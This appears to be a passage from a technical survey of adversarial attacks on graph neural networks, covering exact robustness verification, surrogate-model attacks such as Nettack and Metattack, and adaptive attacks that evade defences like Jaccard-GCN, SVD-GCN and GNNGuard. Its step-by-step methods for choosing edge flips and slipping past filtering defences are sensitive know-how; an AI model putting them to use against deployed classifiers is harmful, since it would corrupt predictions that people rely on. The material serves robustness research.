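*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formulates the search for an attack on networks with nonlinear layers as a mixed-integer program. Each edge that the attacker could change becomes a 0-or-1 variable, as does each ReLU, which either passes its input on or outputs zero. A general-purpose solver then fixes these variables one at a time and computes bounds on the margin for each branch. It stops when it finds an attack or has ruled out every branch.

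Tighter bounds let the solver discard branches sooner. In a small example by Hojny and colleagues, a node's value could lie between −9 and 9 if the attacker could change every edge. Limiting the attacker to three changes narrowed the range to between −4 and 9, and also accounting for the edges the solver had already fixed narrowed it to between −1 and 4.

Hojny and colleagues used two-layer networks that sum over neighbours, and allowed up to ten edge deletions in total and five per node. They proved that 2,223 of the 2,708 nodes in Cora and 2,917 of the 3,312 in CiteSeer were robust, taking well under a second per node on average.

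These high shares depend on allowing the attacker only to delete edges and on testing only one preset wrong class for each node. A node that passed might still flip to another class.

Allowing only deletions makes the problem much smaller, because deletions can't bring new nodes within range of the target. The solver therefore needs only the target's existing neighbourhood. If the attacker can also add edges, any node in the graph could become a neighbour. Hojny and colleagues note that Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate also covers only deletions.

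Liu and colleagues extended exact verification to networks that take the mean or maximum over neighbours, and checked every wrong class. Their tool, GNNev, can handle added edges, but their experiments used only a few sampled candidates per node, so those proofs don't cover an attack like Nettack, which can link the target to any node.

#### Exact minimum budgets

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, computed the exact minimum number of deletions for nearly every node in Cora. Their tool, RobLight, replaces the general solver with two quick tests and a search:

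1. Mark every edge that the attacker could delete as undecided.
2. Run the network with all undecided edges kept. If the label has changed, this is a successful attack.
3. Otherwise, compute bounds on the class scores that hold however the undecided edges turn out. If they show that the old class always wins, discard this branch.
4. If neither test gives an answer, pick an undecided edge near the target. Try deleting it, which uses one unit of the budget, and then try keeping it.

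In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every undecided edge. Lu and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network, so some nodes are likely to remain too hard to solve. But on Cora, they reached their limit of 600 seconds per node for only 17 nodes with sum aggregation and two with mean aggregation.

They report the robustness radius, the largest number of deletions that can never change the label. The minimum budget is one more than that. These are the results for four-layer networks on Cora:

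| Fewest deletions that change the label | Sum over neighbours | Mean over neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 580 | 535 |
| 2 | 349 | 356 |
| 3 | 172 | 212 |
| 4 | 94 | 97 |
| 5 | 39 | 47 |
| 6 or more | 10 | 37 |
| Robust to deletions | 1,447 | 1,422 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 2 |

More than half the nodes withstand deletions, but three-quarters of those that can be flipped in the sum network need only one or two. Lu and colleagues also compared checking one preset wrong class with checking all of them. Over tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, they proved robustness in 84% of cases with one class and 63% with all.

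### The gap between proofs and attacks

On small citation networks, exact verification has almost closed the gap between the fewest edge deletions known to flip a prediction and the largest number proven not to. It has not done so for added edges, which make up most of Nettack's changes. A prediction that no set of deletions can change may still flip when the node gains one edge. Bojchevski and Günnemann certified many more nodes as robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them.

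Even without a certificate, any node that the model classifies correctly needs at least one edge flip. If the GCN in the MiBTack test on Cora started with all 250 targets correct, the true minimum total is between 250 and 330 flips, and at least 170 of the targets were misclassified after a single flip. Testing every single flip on the other targets would raise the lower bound to two for each one that survived.

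The same argument leaves a wide gap on PolBlogs, where MiBTack needed 1,961 edges, or 7.8 per target, and the trivial lower bound is still 250. The true minimum could be well below what any attack has found, and I know of no exact verifier that could determine it for a GCN when the attacker can link the target to any blog.

### Why nodes with more links need more flips

A new neighbour has less influence on a node that already has many. Suppose the target has d neighbours, and that the target and each neighbour have an equal vote for the old class. Each added neighbour votes for the new class with strength r. After k additions, the label changes if

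k · r > d + 1

The number of edges needed grows in proportion to the number of votes for the old class. If new neighbours are as strong as old ones (r = 1), the attacker needs d + 2 edges. Deleting an old neighbour removes one vote, so in this case it helps as much as adding a new one.

This happens to match the budget that Zügner and colleagues set for Nettack. In practice, the attacker can choose neighbours that strongly favour the new class and have few links, which makes r larger. With r = 3, a target with four neighbours needs two added edges instead of six.

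The attacks by Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. On Cora and CiteSeer, the number of edge changes MiBTack needed to flip a node's prediction rose with the node's degree, but for many nodes it was less than half the degree. With a GCN, the number needed per target was roughly 30% of the graph's average degree in Cora, PolBlogs and PubMed, and about 50% in CiteSeer.

A budget that ignores degree would therefore treat nodes very unevenly. Five flips are more than enough for most papers in Cora but may be too few for a blog with 100 links. Setting the budget relative to degree corrects for this, but researchers do it in different ways. For a node with three links, Nettack's rule allows five changes, while Zhang and colleagues allowed their fixed-budget attacks three. Bojchevski and Günnemann set each node's budget to

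max(d − 11 + s, 0)

where s is the strength of the attack. With s at 10, the node with three links can have two changes. With s at 5, it can have none, and neither can any other node with six links or fewer. A claim that a model withstands a "degree-based budget" can therefore mean very different things.

A minimum-budget attack doesn't require choosing a budget in advance, because it finds the fewest changes that flip each node's prediction. It also weakens the objection that the attack may have changed the node's correct label, since adding one or two links is much less likely to change that label than adding as many links as the node's degree plus two.

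### A margin for retraining

An attack that stops at the first flip may leave a margin so small that retraining could reverse the flip. For example, the theory paper might end up with 0.40 for theory and 0.41 for neural networks.

MiBTack has a setting for this. Instead of stopping when the margin falls below zero, the attacker can require

margin < −γ

(Zhang and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, but they say a larger γ pushes the target further into the wrong class.) With γ at 0.05, the attack on the theory paper would have to continue. With γ at 0.20, the new class would need a probability at least 0.20 higher than theory's.

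Zhang and colleagues tried five values of γ from 0 to 0.20 on Cora and CiteSeer, retraining the models after each attack. As γ rose, fewer targets kept their correct label, and the attack used more edges.

The attacker can apply the same rule to greedy search by continuing until the surrogate loss passes some value above zero. With two classes, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give a margin of −0.20 and a loss of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

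How large γ should be depends on how much the target's prediction varies between training runs. An attacker with the training data could estimate this variation by training several networks on the clean graph and comparing their margins for the target. But no fixed number of edges is certain to work, because the result depends on the random initialization of the next training run, so the minimum budget under poisoning is better defined as the fewest changes that succeed in, say, 95% of runs.

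The certificates above all assume fixed weights, so a node that is provably safe from two deletions may not be safe after the network is retrained.

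## When the attacker needs a surrogate model

Nettack's surrogate replaces a victim model whose weights the attacker doesn't have, and its linear form makes the exact effect of each flip quick to compute. Zügner and colleagues list both advantages on their conference poster. An attacker may need only one of them, so whether a surrogate is useful depends on what the attacker knows and on whether the victim model will be retrained.

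### Evasion with known weights

An attacker who has the victim's weights, and knows that they will stay fixed, does not need a surrogate because they can run the victim itself on any altered graph. Greedy brute force, PGD and MiBTack all work this way. Such an attacker may need to change only one edge. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues used the model's gradients to pick one edge to add or remove for each test node, anywhere in the graph. Accuracy on Cora fell from 80.5% to 29.7%.

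A linear surrogate can still save time, because brute force runs the victim once for every candidate flip, while Nettack only updates some entries of Â². The attacker can get the surrogate's weight matrix W without training, by multiplying the victim's two weight matrices. If the victim is linear, as SGC is, Nettack's scores are exact for the victim too.

### Evasion with unknown weights

An attacker who has the graph and the training labels, but not the weights, can train a surrogate on the same data. The surrogate's weights can differ from the victim's, as long as the two models roughly agree on which nodes are evidence for which class and how much each neighbour counts.

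The ten-node example graph shows how much disagreement an attack can tolerate. Nettack linked v to h and x, which raised the surrogate loss to +0.259. That figure assumes that each new-class node's own features favour the new class by 2. Suppose that the victim averages over neighbours in the same way, but that its weights give these nodes a lead of r instead. The new-class nodes have a total weight of 0.521 in the target's score and the old-class nodes 0.783, so the attack works on the victim if

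0.521 · r > 0.783

or r > 1.50. The two flips therefore transfer as long as the victim's lead for the new-class nodes is no more than about a quarter smaller than the surrogate's.

With a budget of three, Nettack would next delete v–a. This raises the surrogate loss to +0.636 and lowers the threshold for r to 0.95. The extra change gives the attack a safety margin in case the victim model differs from the surrogate.

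### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, even an attacker who has stolen the victim model's current weights needs a surrogate model, because the prediction will come from weights that the operator has yet to train on the altered graph. The current weights are only an estimate of those future weights.

Nettack keeps W fixed while it chooses flips, so it leaves out any effect that a flip has through training. Metattack, the attack on overall accuracy by Zügner and Günnemann, includes this effect by differentiating through the training process. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as treating the graph like a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training starts. One round works like this:

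1. Train a surrogate on the current graph G. Each training step changes the weights by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L_train(θₜ, G), where α is the step size.
2. Compute the slope of the attack loss for every node pair, counting the effect of that pair on all the training steps. This slope is the meta-gradient.
3. Flip the pair with the most promising meta-gradient, then retrain and repeat.

If training ends after T steps, the chain rule splits the meta-gradient into two parts:

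dL_atk/dG = ∂L_atk/∂G + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dG)

The first part is the ordinary gradient with the weights held fixed. The second part measures how the edge affects the attack loss by changing the trained weights.

A model with a single weight w shows why the second part matters. The model multiplies w by a node's averaged feature to get the node's score. The only labelled node has an averaged feature of g, and training should bring its score to 1. With a loss of ½(wg − 1)², a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 1, one training step gives w = g. If the target's averaged feature is 1, its score is also g.

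Now the attacker adds an edge at the labelled node, far from the target, and g drops from 1 to 0.7. The target's averaged feature hasn't changed, so an attack with fixed weights would give this edge a value of zero. But after retraining, the target's score falls from 1 to 0.7.

Metattack still needs a surrogate because the attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or its random initial weights. It only removes the assumption that training on the altered graph gives the same weights as training on the original. It still chooses edges by their gradients, so it can misrank the effects of adding or removing whole edges.

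The same method could attack one node if the attack loss counted only that node, and in their 2019 summary Zügner and colleagues describe meta-gradients as an alternative to Nettack's approach. Nettack's tests show that direct attacks leave little room for improvement. Influencer attacks leave more, and they depend more on changes away from the target.

### Nettack's transfer tests

Zügner and colleagues tested transfer by training victim models on the graphs that Nettack had altered. They used five random splits of each dataset. In each split, they chose 40 targets from the unlabelled nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 others at random. They gave Nettack its usual budget and trained each victim model ten times per attack.

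This table gives the fraction of targets that the retrained models still classified correctly:

| Dataset and victim | No attack | Direct attack | Influencer attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| CiteSeer, Column Network | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
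| CiteSeer, DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs, Column Network | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

The clean accuracies of Column Networks and DeepWalk are probably swapped in the 2018 paper. As printed, they imply that an influencer attack on PolBlogs raised DeepWalk's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.91. The poster lists the two models' values in the opposite order on all three datasets, and the 2019 summary agrees with the poster on Cora-ML and CiteSeer. DeepWalk's clean accuracy would then be 0.84 on Cora-ML, 0.76 on CiteSeer and 0.92 on PolBlogs. This correction hardly affects the results on the two citation networks. On PolBlogs, however, the clean accuracy of Column Networks is 0.63 in the poster but 0.82 in the 2019 summary, so it is unclear how much the attack lowered it.

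The DeepWalk result is the most surprising because DeepWalk ignores node features and has no graph convolutions, so it has little in common with the surrogate beyond the graph itself. Nettack changed only edges in this test, but DeepWalk still got almost every prediction wrong. Random links to other classes also reduced DeepWalk's accuracy, though less, so part of the damage comes from linking nodes of different classes and the rest from Nettack's choice of nodes.

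Column Networks were the most robust to direct attacks. They use separate weights for a node's own features and its neighbours' features, whereas a GCN averages the two first. This could let them rely less on new neighbours, although Zügner and colleagues don't test that explanation.

### Which surrogate for which victim?

The evidence is mixed on whether a surrogate works best when it shares the victim's architecture. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks that could each change one edge before the victim was trained. When Nettack used a GCN surrogate on Cora, a GCN victim misclassified 34% of targets, GIN (which sums over neighbours) 46%, and GraphSAGE (which combines a node's own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors) 58%.

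So the victim most like the surrogate was the least affected. But a random edge change alone led to misclassification rates of 2%, 17% and 19% for the same three victims, so Nettack's advantage over random changes was 32, 29 and 39 percentage points, a much smaller spread. A high misclassification rate on a new architecture can mean that the attack transfers well or that the victim makes many mistakes anyway.

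For such comparisons, Wu and colleagues propose the accuracy-based adversarial transferability rate, which measures how attacks made on one model affect another. Comparing this rate with the effect of random changes would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

Transfer is harder when victim models process the data very differently. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning* (2026) considers graphs whose nodes carry text, where the victim may be a graph neural network or a pre-trained language model. Many of these language models are available only through an online interface, so the attacker can't compute their gradients. The paper proposes BadGraph, an attack meant to work on both kinds of model.

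### Seeing only part of the graph

A surrogate can be trained on only part of the graph. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack just the part of Cora-ML around each target, adding the target's neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until the subgraph reached a chosen size. They used Nettack to train the surrogate and choose the flips on this subgraph, then made the same flips in the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

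When the attacker could see 10% of the graph, or about 280 papers, direct attacks still did significant damage, though they needed more flips than with the full graph. Influencer attacks needed even more flips and succeeded only when the attacker could see 75% of the graph.

The 10% was the part of the graph that matters most for the target's prediction, not a random sample. For a typical paper, it would include everything within two links. Because nearby papers tend to share the target's topic, the attacker mainly lost possible new neighbours and training labels from other topics. A random 10% of the papers would be much less useful, since it would leave out most of the target's own links.

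*Blackknife*, the 2026 attack that keeps each target's degree fixed, works with an even narrower view. The attacker sees only the links of the target nodes themselves, not those of their neighbours, and never queries the victim. *Blackknife* calls this a strict black-box setting, but the attack still uses a surrogate. It is designed for heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node and link, such as films linked to their actors and directors. It works in four steps:

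1. Choose 10% of the nodes of the type under attack as targets. Collect their links, features and true labels, and train one surrogate on all of them, with separate weights for each type of link.
2. For each target, list the links it could lose and the nodes it could gain. The possible new neighbours are the 5% of nodes of each type whose features are most similar to those of the target's existing neighbours.
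3. Give each possible change a weight between 0 and 1 and improve the weights with projected gradient steps on the surrogate. Penalties discourage new links that look less natural than the deleted ones, and local structures that a detector could recognise as altered.
4. Turn the weights into whole changes by pairing each deletion with an added link of the same type.

The tests covered three datasets, five kinds of victim and budgets of one to three pairs of changes. *Blackknife* had the highest average success rate in 41 of the 45 combinations. With three pairs, it flipped between 54% and 84% of the targets that the victim had classified correctly.

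Part of this success needs no surrogate. Against one kind of victim, HGT, *Blackknife* had success rates of 84.3% on ACM (research papers), 69.0% on DBLP (authors) and 63.0% on IMDB (films). It beat random rewiring with the same budget by 52.5, 28.0 and 24.2 percentage points, so random rewiring must have flipped roughly 32% to 41% of the targets. The surrogate contributed most where local data best predicted the labels. A separate model that saw only each node's direct links reached a test accuracy of 92% on ACM, 79% on DBLP and 56% on IMDB. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the surrogate's quality limits the attack.

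The need for labels is a serious restriction. An attacker who wants to flip one account's label would first have to find many similar accounts with known labels. The paper acknowledges that its method is less suitable when only a few targets are observable.

### Queries instead of a surrogate

An attacker who can query the victim model can use its outputs to score changes. Greedy brute force works this way, since it needs only those outputs. The attacker can rank changes that don't flip the label if the model returns probabilities, but not if it returns only labels, because the output is then the same for every such change.

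RL-S2V, a 2018 attack by Dai and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to get around this. According to Wu and colleagues, it needs only the victim's predicted labels to learn a policy for changing the graph. Its node-classification version could only delete edges, and Finkelshtein and colleagues say this is why it lowered accuracy by at most 10%. In the *Blackknife* tests, RL-S2V had a lower average success rate than *Blackknife* in all 45 combinations, even though *Blackknife* made no queries. But RL-S2V wasn't designed for graphs with several types of link, so this result doesn't show whether queries or surrogates work better in general.

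An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate. Finkelshtein and colleagues describe an attacker who collects the victim model's predictions, trains an imitation model on them, and then attacks the imitation. This may be more practical than using queries to score flips, because the attacker would have to create each new link on a live social network to test it, and thousands of such tests would be conspicuous. An imitation model can learn from the victim model's predictions on the unchanged graph.

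Queries are less useful to the attacker in a poisoning attack, because the answers come from the current model, which has not been trained on the changed graph. To score a flip by its real effect, the attacker would have to wait for the model to be retrained each time.

### Structural rules

Some attackers cannot query the target model and lack the data to train a surrogate. They can still exploit general properties of graph neural networks, such as the extra weight that a GCN gives to neighbours with few links.

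Finkelshtein and colleagues tested a rule based on this. Their attacker changes the features of one node to flip the label of another, with the victim model's weights fixed. They compared three ways to choose the attacker node: at random within the target's reach, by the steepest gradient, and by taking the target's neighbour with the fewest links.

| Test accuracy | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
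| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Random attacker node | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Steepest gradient | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| Neighbour with fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |

The rule did better than the gradient on all three citation networks. On Twitter the gradient was slightly ahead, but results there varied so much between runs that the difference means little. The rule only chooses the attacker node, however, and in these tests gradients still determined which features to change.

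*Structack*, by Hussain, Duricic and colleagues, goes further and chooses edges using only the graph's structure, without any features or labels. It selects them based on how central and how similar nodes are. The attack aims to lower a model's overall performance, which is easier with so little information than flipping one particular label. Without features or labels, it is hard to tell which new neighbours would change a given target's predicted class.

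*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) presents TANDIS, a method for attacking chosen targets without knowing the victim model or its task. TANDIS is designed to distort the target's neighbourhood as much as possible, on the assumption that any model that uses the neighbourhood will perform worse. Finding the largest distortion is NP-hard, so TANDIS trains a network with reinforcement learning to find good changes. The attacker therefore needs no surrogate for the victim, but must still train this network.

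### Patterns in the chosen edges

Even an attacker who has a surrogate may not need to score every candidate edge, because successful edges have a lot in common. Most of Nettack's changes add links, nearly all of these join nodes of different classes, and the new neighbours tend to have few links. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the longer journal version of the Nettack paper, presents its study of such patterns as a first step towards detecting attacks.

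In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) look for a few "bad actor" nodes that can flip the label of almost any target when the attacker changes the target's links to them. The attacker then runs the compute-intensive search once per graph instead of once per target.

GOttack, by Alom and colleagues, uses a node's structural role instead. It first counts the graph's graphlets, which are small connected patterns of two to five nodes. Two positions in a graphlet belong to the same orbit if swapping them leaves the pattern unchanged. In a chain of five papers, the two end papers share an orbit, the middle paper has its own, and the remaining two share a third. There are 73 orbits in total.

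GOttack uses two of them. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node chain. Orbit 18 is the tip of the long arm of a fork, in which a central node has two single neighbours and one arm of two nodes. The attack then works as follows:

1. Count how often each node occupies each of the 73 orbits, and note its two most frequent ones.
2. Keep the nodes for which these two are orbits 15 and 18, in either order.
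3. Score the edges between the target and these nodes on Nettack's linear surrogate.
4. Flip the edge with the highest loss, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

The counting happens once per graph and took 0.17 seconds on Cora. About 24% of Cora's nodes pass the filter, so a direct attack scores roughly 600 candidates per round instead of 2,484. The total running time fell by a smaller proportion, from 59.6 seconds with Nettack to 48.3 with GOttack. On BlogCatalog, a dense network of bloggers, it fell from 917 to 512 seconds, but on PubMed GOttack was slightly slower than Nettack.

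The filter is based on the edges that existing attacks already choose. Alom and colleagues counted how often Nettack picked a node of this kind:

| | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first edges | Share of its second edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| CiteSeer | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

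The preference is strong on the first three graphs but not on the other two. On PubMed, Nettack chose these nodes about as often as chance would predict for the first edge, and half as often for the second. On BlogCatalog, the preference appears only at the second edge. The pattern therefore does not hold on every graph, and an attacker would have to check it on each one.

Alom and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance. Nodes at the ends of chains are far from most others, and in a homophilous graph distant nodes are more likely to have a different label. Low degree is another likely reason, since nodes at the edge of a graph often have few links. The two explanations suggest different ways to filter nodes, and an attacker with a surrogate could combine the surrogate's predicted classes with the nodes' degrees.

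A filter like this can save time but can't improve the first flip on the surrogate. Nettack scores all the nodes that GOttack scores and many others, so its first flip is at least as good, apart from edges that Nettack's degree test forbids. GOttack's slightly better benchmark results must have another cause, such as the degree test or differences between the surrogate and the victims.

Simple patterns also can't replace the whole search. In the minimum-budget tests on Cora, an attack that only picked the right class to link to needed more than three times as many edges as Nettack.

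These are the attacker's main options in each case:

| Attacker's situation | Surrogate needed? | Possible methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion, weights known | No, but a linear one speeds up scoring | Brute force, PGD, MiBTack |
| Evasion, weights unknown, data known | Yes | Nettack, SGA |
| Poisoning, data known | Yes, even if the current weights are known | Nettack, Metattack |
| Evasion, queries allowed | No, but queries can train one | Brute force, RL-S2V, imitation model |
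| Only part of the graph visible, no queries | Yes, trained on the visible part | Nettack on a subgraph, *Blackknife* |
| Only the graph's structure visible | No | *Structack* |

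## Surrogate weights or the defended model's own

Until 2022, researchers who proposed graph neural networks meant to resist attacks nearly always tested them by computing an attack on an ordinary GCN and then running the defended model on the changed graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues categorised 49 published defences and found that almost none of the papers had tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. A transferred attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker used the budget on edges that the defence discards, and the measured accuracy doesn't show which.

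### Four defences

Jaccard-GCN deletes suspicious edges and then trains an ordinary GCN. For each edge, it divides the number of words shared by the two papers it connects by the number that appear in either paper. It deletes the edge if this ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is no higher than a threshold. Two papers with 20 words each that share only one word have a similarity of 1/39, or 0.026, so a threshold of 0.03 removes the edge between them.

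SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and the defence keeps only the strongest, 50 of them in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. A new link between two nodes with few links adds little to these patterns, so the approximation removes most of its weight.

RGCN gives each node a mean and a variance for every hidden feature instead of a single number. It multiplies each feature by exp(−γ × variance), so with γ = 1 a feature with a variance of 2 shrinks to about 14% of its original size. Features with higher variance therefore have less influence on neighbouring nodes.

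GNNGuard compares the vectors of linked nodes before each layer and cuts a link if their cosine similarity is below 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. GNNGuard gives the remaining links more weight the more similar their nodes are.

Developers of such defences often found a property that distinguished the edges added by one attack, such as Nettack, and built a filter based on it. Testing the filter with the same attack reveals little about how well it works against an attacker who avoids that property.

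### How a transferred attack fails

On Cora, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks which cut a GCN's accuracy on the target nodes to 0 left Jaccard-GCN's accuracy at about 70%. They then restricted MiBTack's search to edges that pass the Jaccard filter. To attack RGCN, they ran MiBTack on RGCN itself instead of on a GCN. Accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to 0, and the attacks needed only slightly more edges.

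The 70% probably overstates how well the filter works. The attacks stopped as soon as the label flipped on the GCN, and for most of MiBTack's targets on Cora that took a single edge. Removing that edge undoes the attack, but an attack with a few spare edges might survive the filter.

The ten-node example graph shows how an attacker can get around a filter. Suppose the target v shares no words with the hub h but shares enough with x and y for links to them to pass the filter. Nettack links v to h and x, which gives a surrogate loss of +0.259. Jaccard-GCN deletes v–h, and the remaining link v–x gives a loss of only −0.354, so the label stays the same. If the search excludes v–h from the start, it links v to x and then to y. Both links survive, and the loss is +0.079, which is a smaller margin than without the filter but still flips the label with the same budget.

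### Knowing the weights or knowing the filter

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran Nettack with a surrogate GCN's weights and with the defended model's own. Using the defended model's weights rarely made the attack stronger. The attack became much stronger when they changed its search to account for which edges the defence discards, as they did for Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN.

This is because the model's weights determine only one part of Nettack's linear score, how far each node's own features favour the new class. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN change the influence of each node on the target, P(v, u), by changing which links carry features and how strongly. But Nettack computes P(v, u) from the unfiltered graph, whatever weights it uses.

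If the weights in the example graph make the new-class nodes' own features favour the new class by r instead of 2, linking v to h gives a loss of −0.884 + 0.321r, and linking v to x gives −0.926 + 0.286r. The first loss is higher for every positive r, so Nettack starts with the link to h, which Jaccard-GCN will delete.

### Adding the defence to Nettack's score

For Jaccard-GCN, the fix is to remove the filtered edges from the list of candidates. SVD-GCN is harder because it weakens different edges by different amounts. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of a change between nodes i and j would survive the approximation:

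W(i, j) = [keep(i) + keep(j)] / 2

Here keep(i) is the sum of the squares of node i's entries in the patterns that the defence retains. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high for nodes that dominate a strong pattern. The new score is

adapted score = surrogate loss after the flip + log W(i, j)

W here is not the model's weight matrix. The surrogate loss is on a log scale, so adding log W multiplies the new class's odds by W. An edge that survives in full has a W of 1 and keeps its score. An edge with a W of 0.05 loses 3.0 from its score.

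On the example graph, an approximation that keeps the four strongest patterns preserves the hub's links and the target's two links but erases x–y. The value of keep is 1 for v and h, 0.5 for a and b, 0.25 for each leaf of the hub, and 0 for x and y. The link v–h has a W of 1 and is still the best first flip. The second choice changes:

| Second flip, after v–h | Surrogate loss | W | log W | Adapted score |
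| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add v–x | +0.259 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.434 |
| Add a link to a leaf of h | +0.151 | 0.625 | −0.470 | −0.319 |
| Delete v–a | +0.106 | 0.75 | −0.288 | −0.182 |

Ordinary Nettack adds v–x, while the adapted version deletes v–a. This example only illustrates the scoring, because one new edge in such a small graph changes the strongest patterns. The method assumes that these patterns stay roughly the same, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that they did in practice.

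The adapted score ranks flips but no longer measures the loss. If an edge disappears completely, the true loss is the same as before the flip, but the formula gives minus infinity. This doesn't hurt a greedy search, because the attacker wants to avoid such edges anyway.

The same weights helped other attacks. A brute-force search could skip every edge with a W below 0.2 and start with the edges most likely to survive.

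The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN added edges to nodes with many links, whereas Nettack usually adds edges to nodes with few. In attacks on all test nodes of Cora ML, changes equal to 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%, far worse than an ordinary GCN. Deleting edges worked unusually well against GNNGuard, although most of Nettack's changes are additions. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that one set of changes is unlikely to beat every defence.

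### Running the attack on the defended model

An attacker can also drop the linear formula and take gradients from the defended model itself. MiBTack did this with RGCN, using the model's whole computation, including the step that shrinks uncertain features. This is why running MiBTack on RGCN could help even though putting a defence's weights into Nettack rarely did.

The gradients have to be usable, however. Jaccard-GCN's are, because a filtered edge has a gradient of zero, so the attack skips it. With SVD-GCN, small changes to the graph make the gradients unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the decomposition with the weights W during the attack. For GNNGuard, they rearranged the code so that the similarity cut-off no longer blocked the gradients, and raised a small constant from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² to keep the calculation stable. They used these modified versions only to find changes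 to the graph, which they then tested on the complete defence.

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked the same models with changes computed on a two-layer GCN and with changes computed on each model itself. These are the accuracies across all test nodes of Cora ML after evasion attacks with a budget of 20% of the edges. RUNG is their defence.

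| Model | Attack computed on a GCN | Attack computed on the model itself | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 62.1% | 60.9% | 1.2 |
| RGCN | 64.4% | 59.8% | 4.6 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 68.4% | 60.0% | 8.4 |
| RUNG | 81.3% | 71.8% | 9.5 |
| GNNGuard | 74.8% | 63.1% | 11.7 |

The surrogate works in the same way as the ordinary GCN, so attacking the GCN directly mainly gives the attacker its exact weights. The difference between the transferred and direct attacks is 1.2 percentage points. For GNNGuard, where a direct attack also gives the attacker the defence's mechanism, the difference is almost ten times as large. Jaccard-GCN and RGCN appear more robust than a GCN under transferred attacks, but slightly less robust under direct ones.

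Hou and colleagues also attacked RUNG using a second copy of RUNG with different weights, and the attack was only slightly weaker than one using the real model. These attacks targeted many nodes at once, so the differences could be larger or smaller for a single target. Still, the results agree with what Mujkanovic and colleagues found for Nettack.

Ngo and colleagues found almost no difference between attacking single nodes with a fixed surrogate and with the defended model itself. They ran PR-BCD both ways against two defences, RobustGCN (also called RGCN) and ElasticGNN, which limits how far a very different neighbour can pull a node's vector. On Squirrel and Chameleon, two heterophilous graphs, each version did better in 10 of the 20 evasion tests. Their misclassification rates never differed by more than five percentage points.

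This conflicts less with the other results than it seems. RGCN also had the smallest difference of the four defences in the table above, and neither RGCN nor ElasticGNN deletes edges below a cut-off. An attack run on a defended model may also be poorly suited to that model. Hou and colleagues left ElasticGNN out of their main adaptive tests because they thought it was unclear how to adapt an attack to it. The surrogate may have been good enough in these tests, or the attack run on the defended model may have been weak.

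### The 40% drop

Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defences before running any experiments, so they could not select those that turned out to be easy to break. For attacks on single nodes, they plotted the share of targets still correctly classified as the budget rose, and measured robustness by the area under this curve. For attacks on all test nodes, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links, since below that accuracy the operator would do better to discard the graph. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

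The 40% covers both kinds of attack, so it isn't an estimate for Nettack or for single nodes alone. Some of the drop may also come from trying more attacks. The transferred single-node attack was always Nettack on a GCN, while the adaptive result used the strongest of several attacks at each budget, including ones borrowed from other models.

The comparison with an undefended GCN is more damaging to the defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the GCN as well as the defences. For example, they raised its hidden units from 16 to 64 and its dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training) from 0.5 to 0.9. An untuned GCN would have made the defences look better than they are. In the single-node tests, most defences were at best slightly better than the tuned GCN, and in the tests on all nodes, almost half did worse.

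Even these results may overstate how robust the defences are, because better attacks may exist. Researchers have spent years refining attacks on GCNs, so the GCN's score is probably closer to its true robustness than the defences' scores are to theirs.

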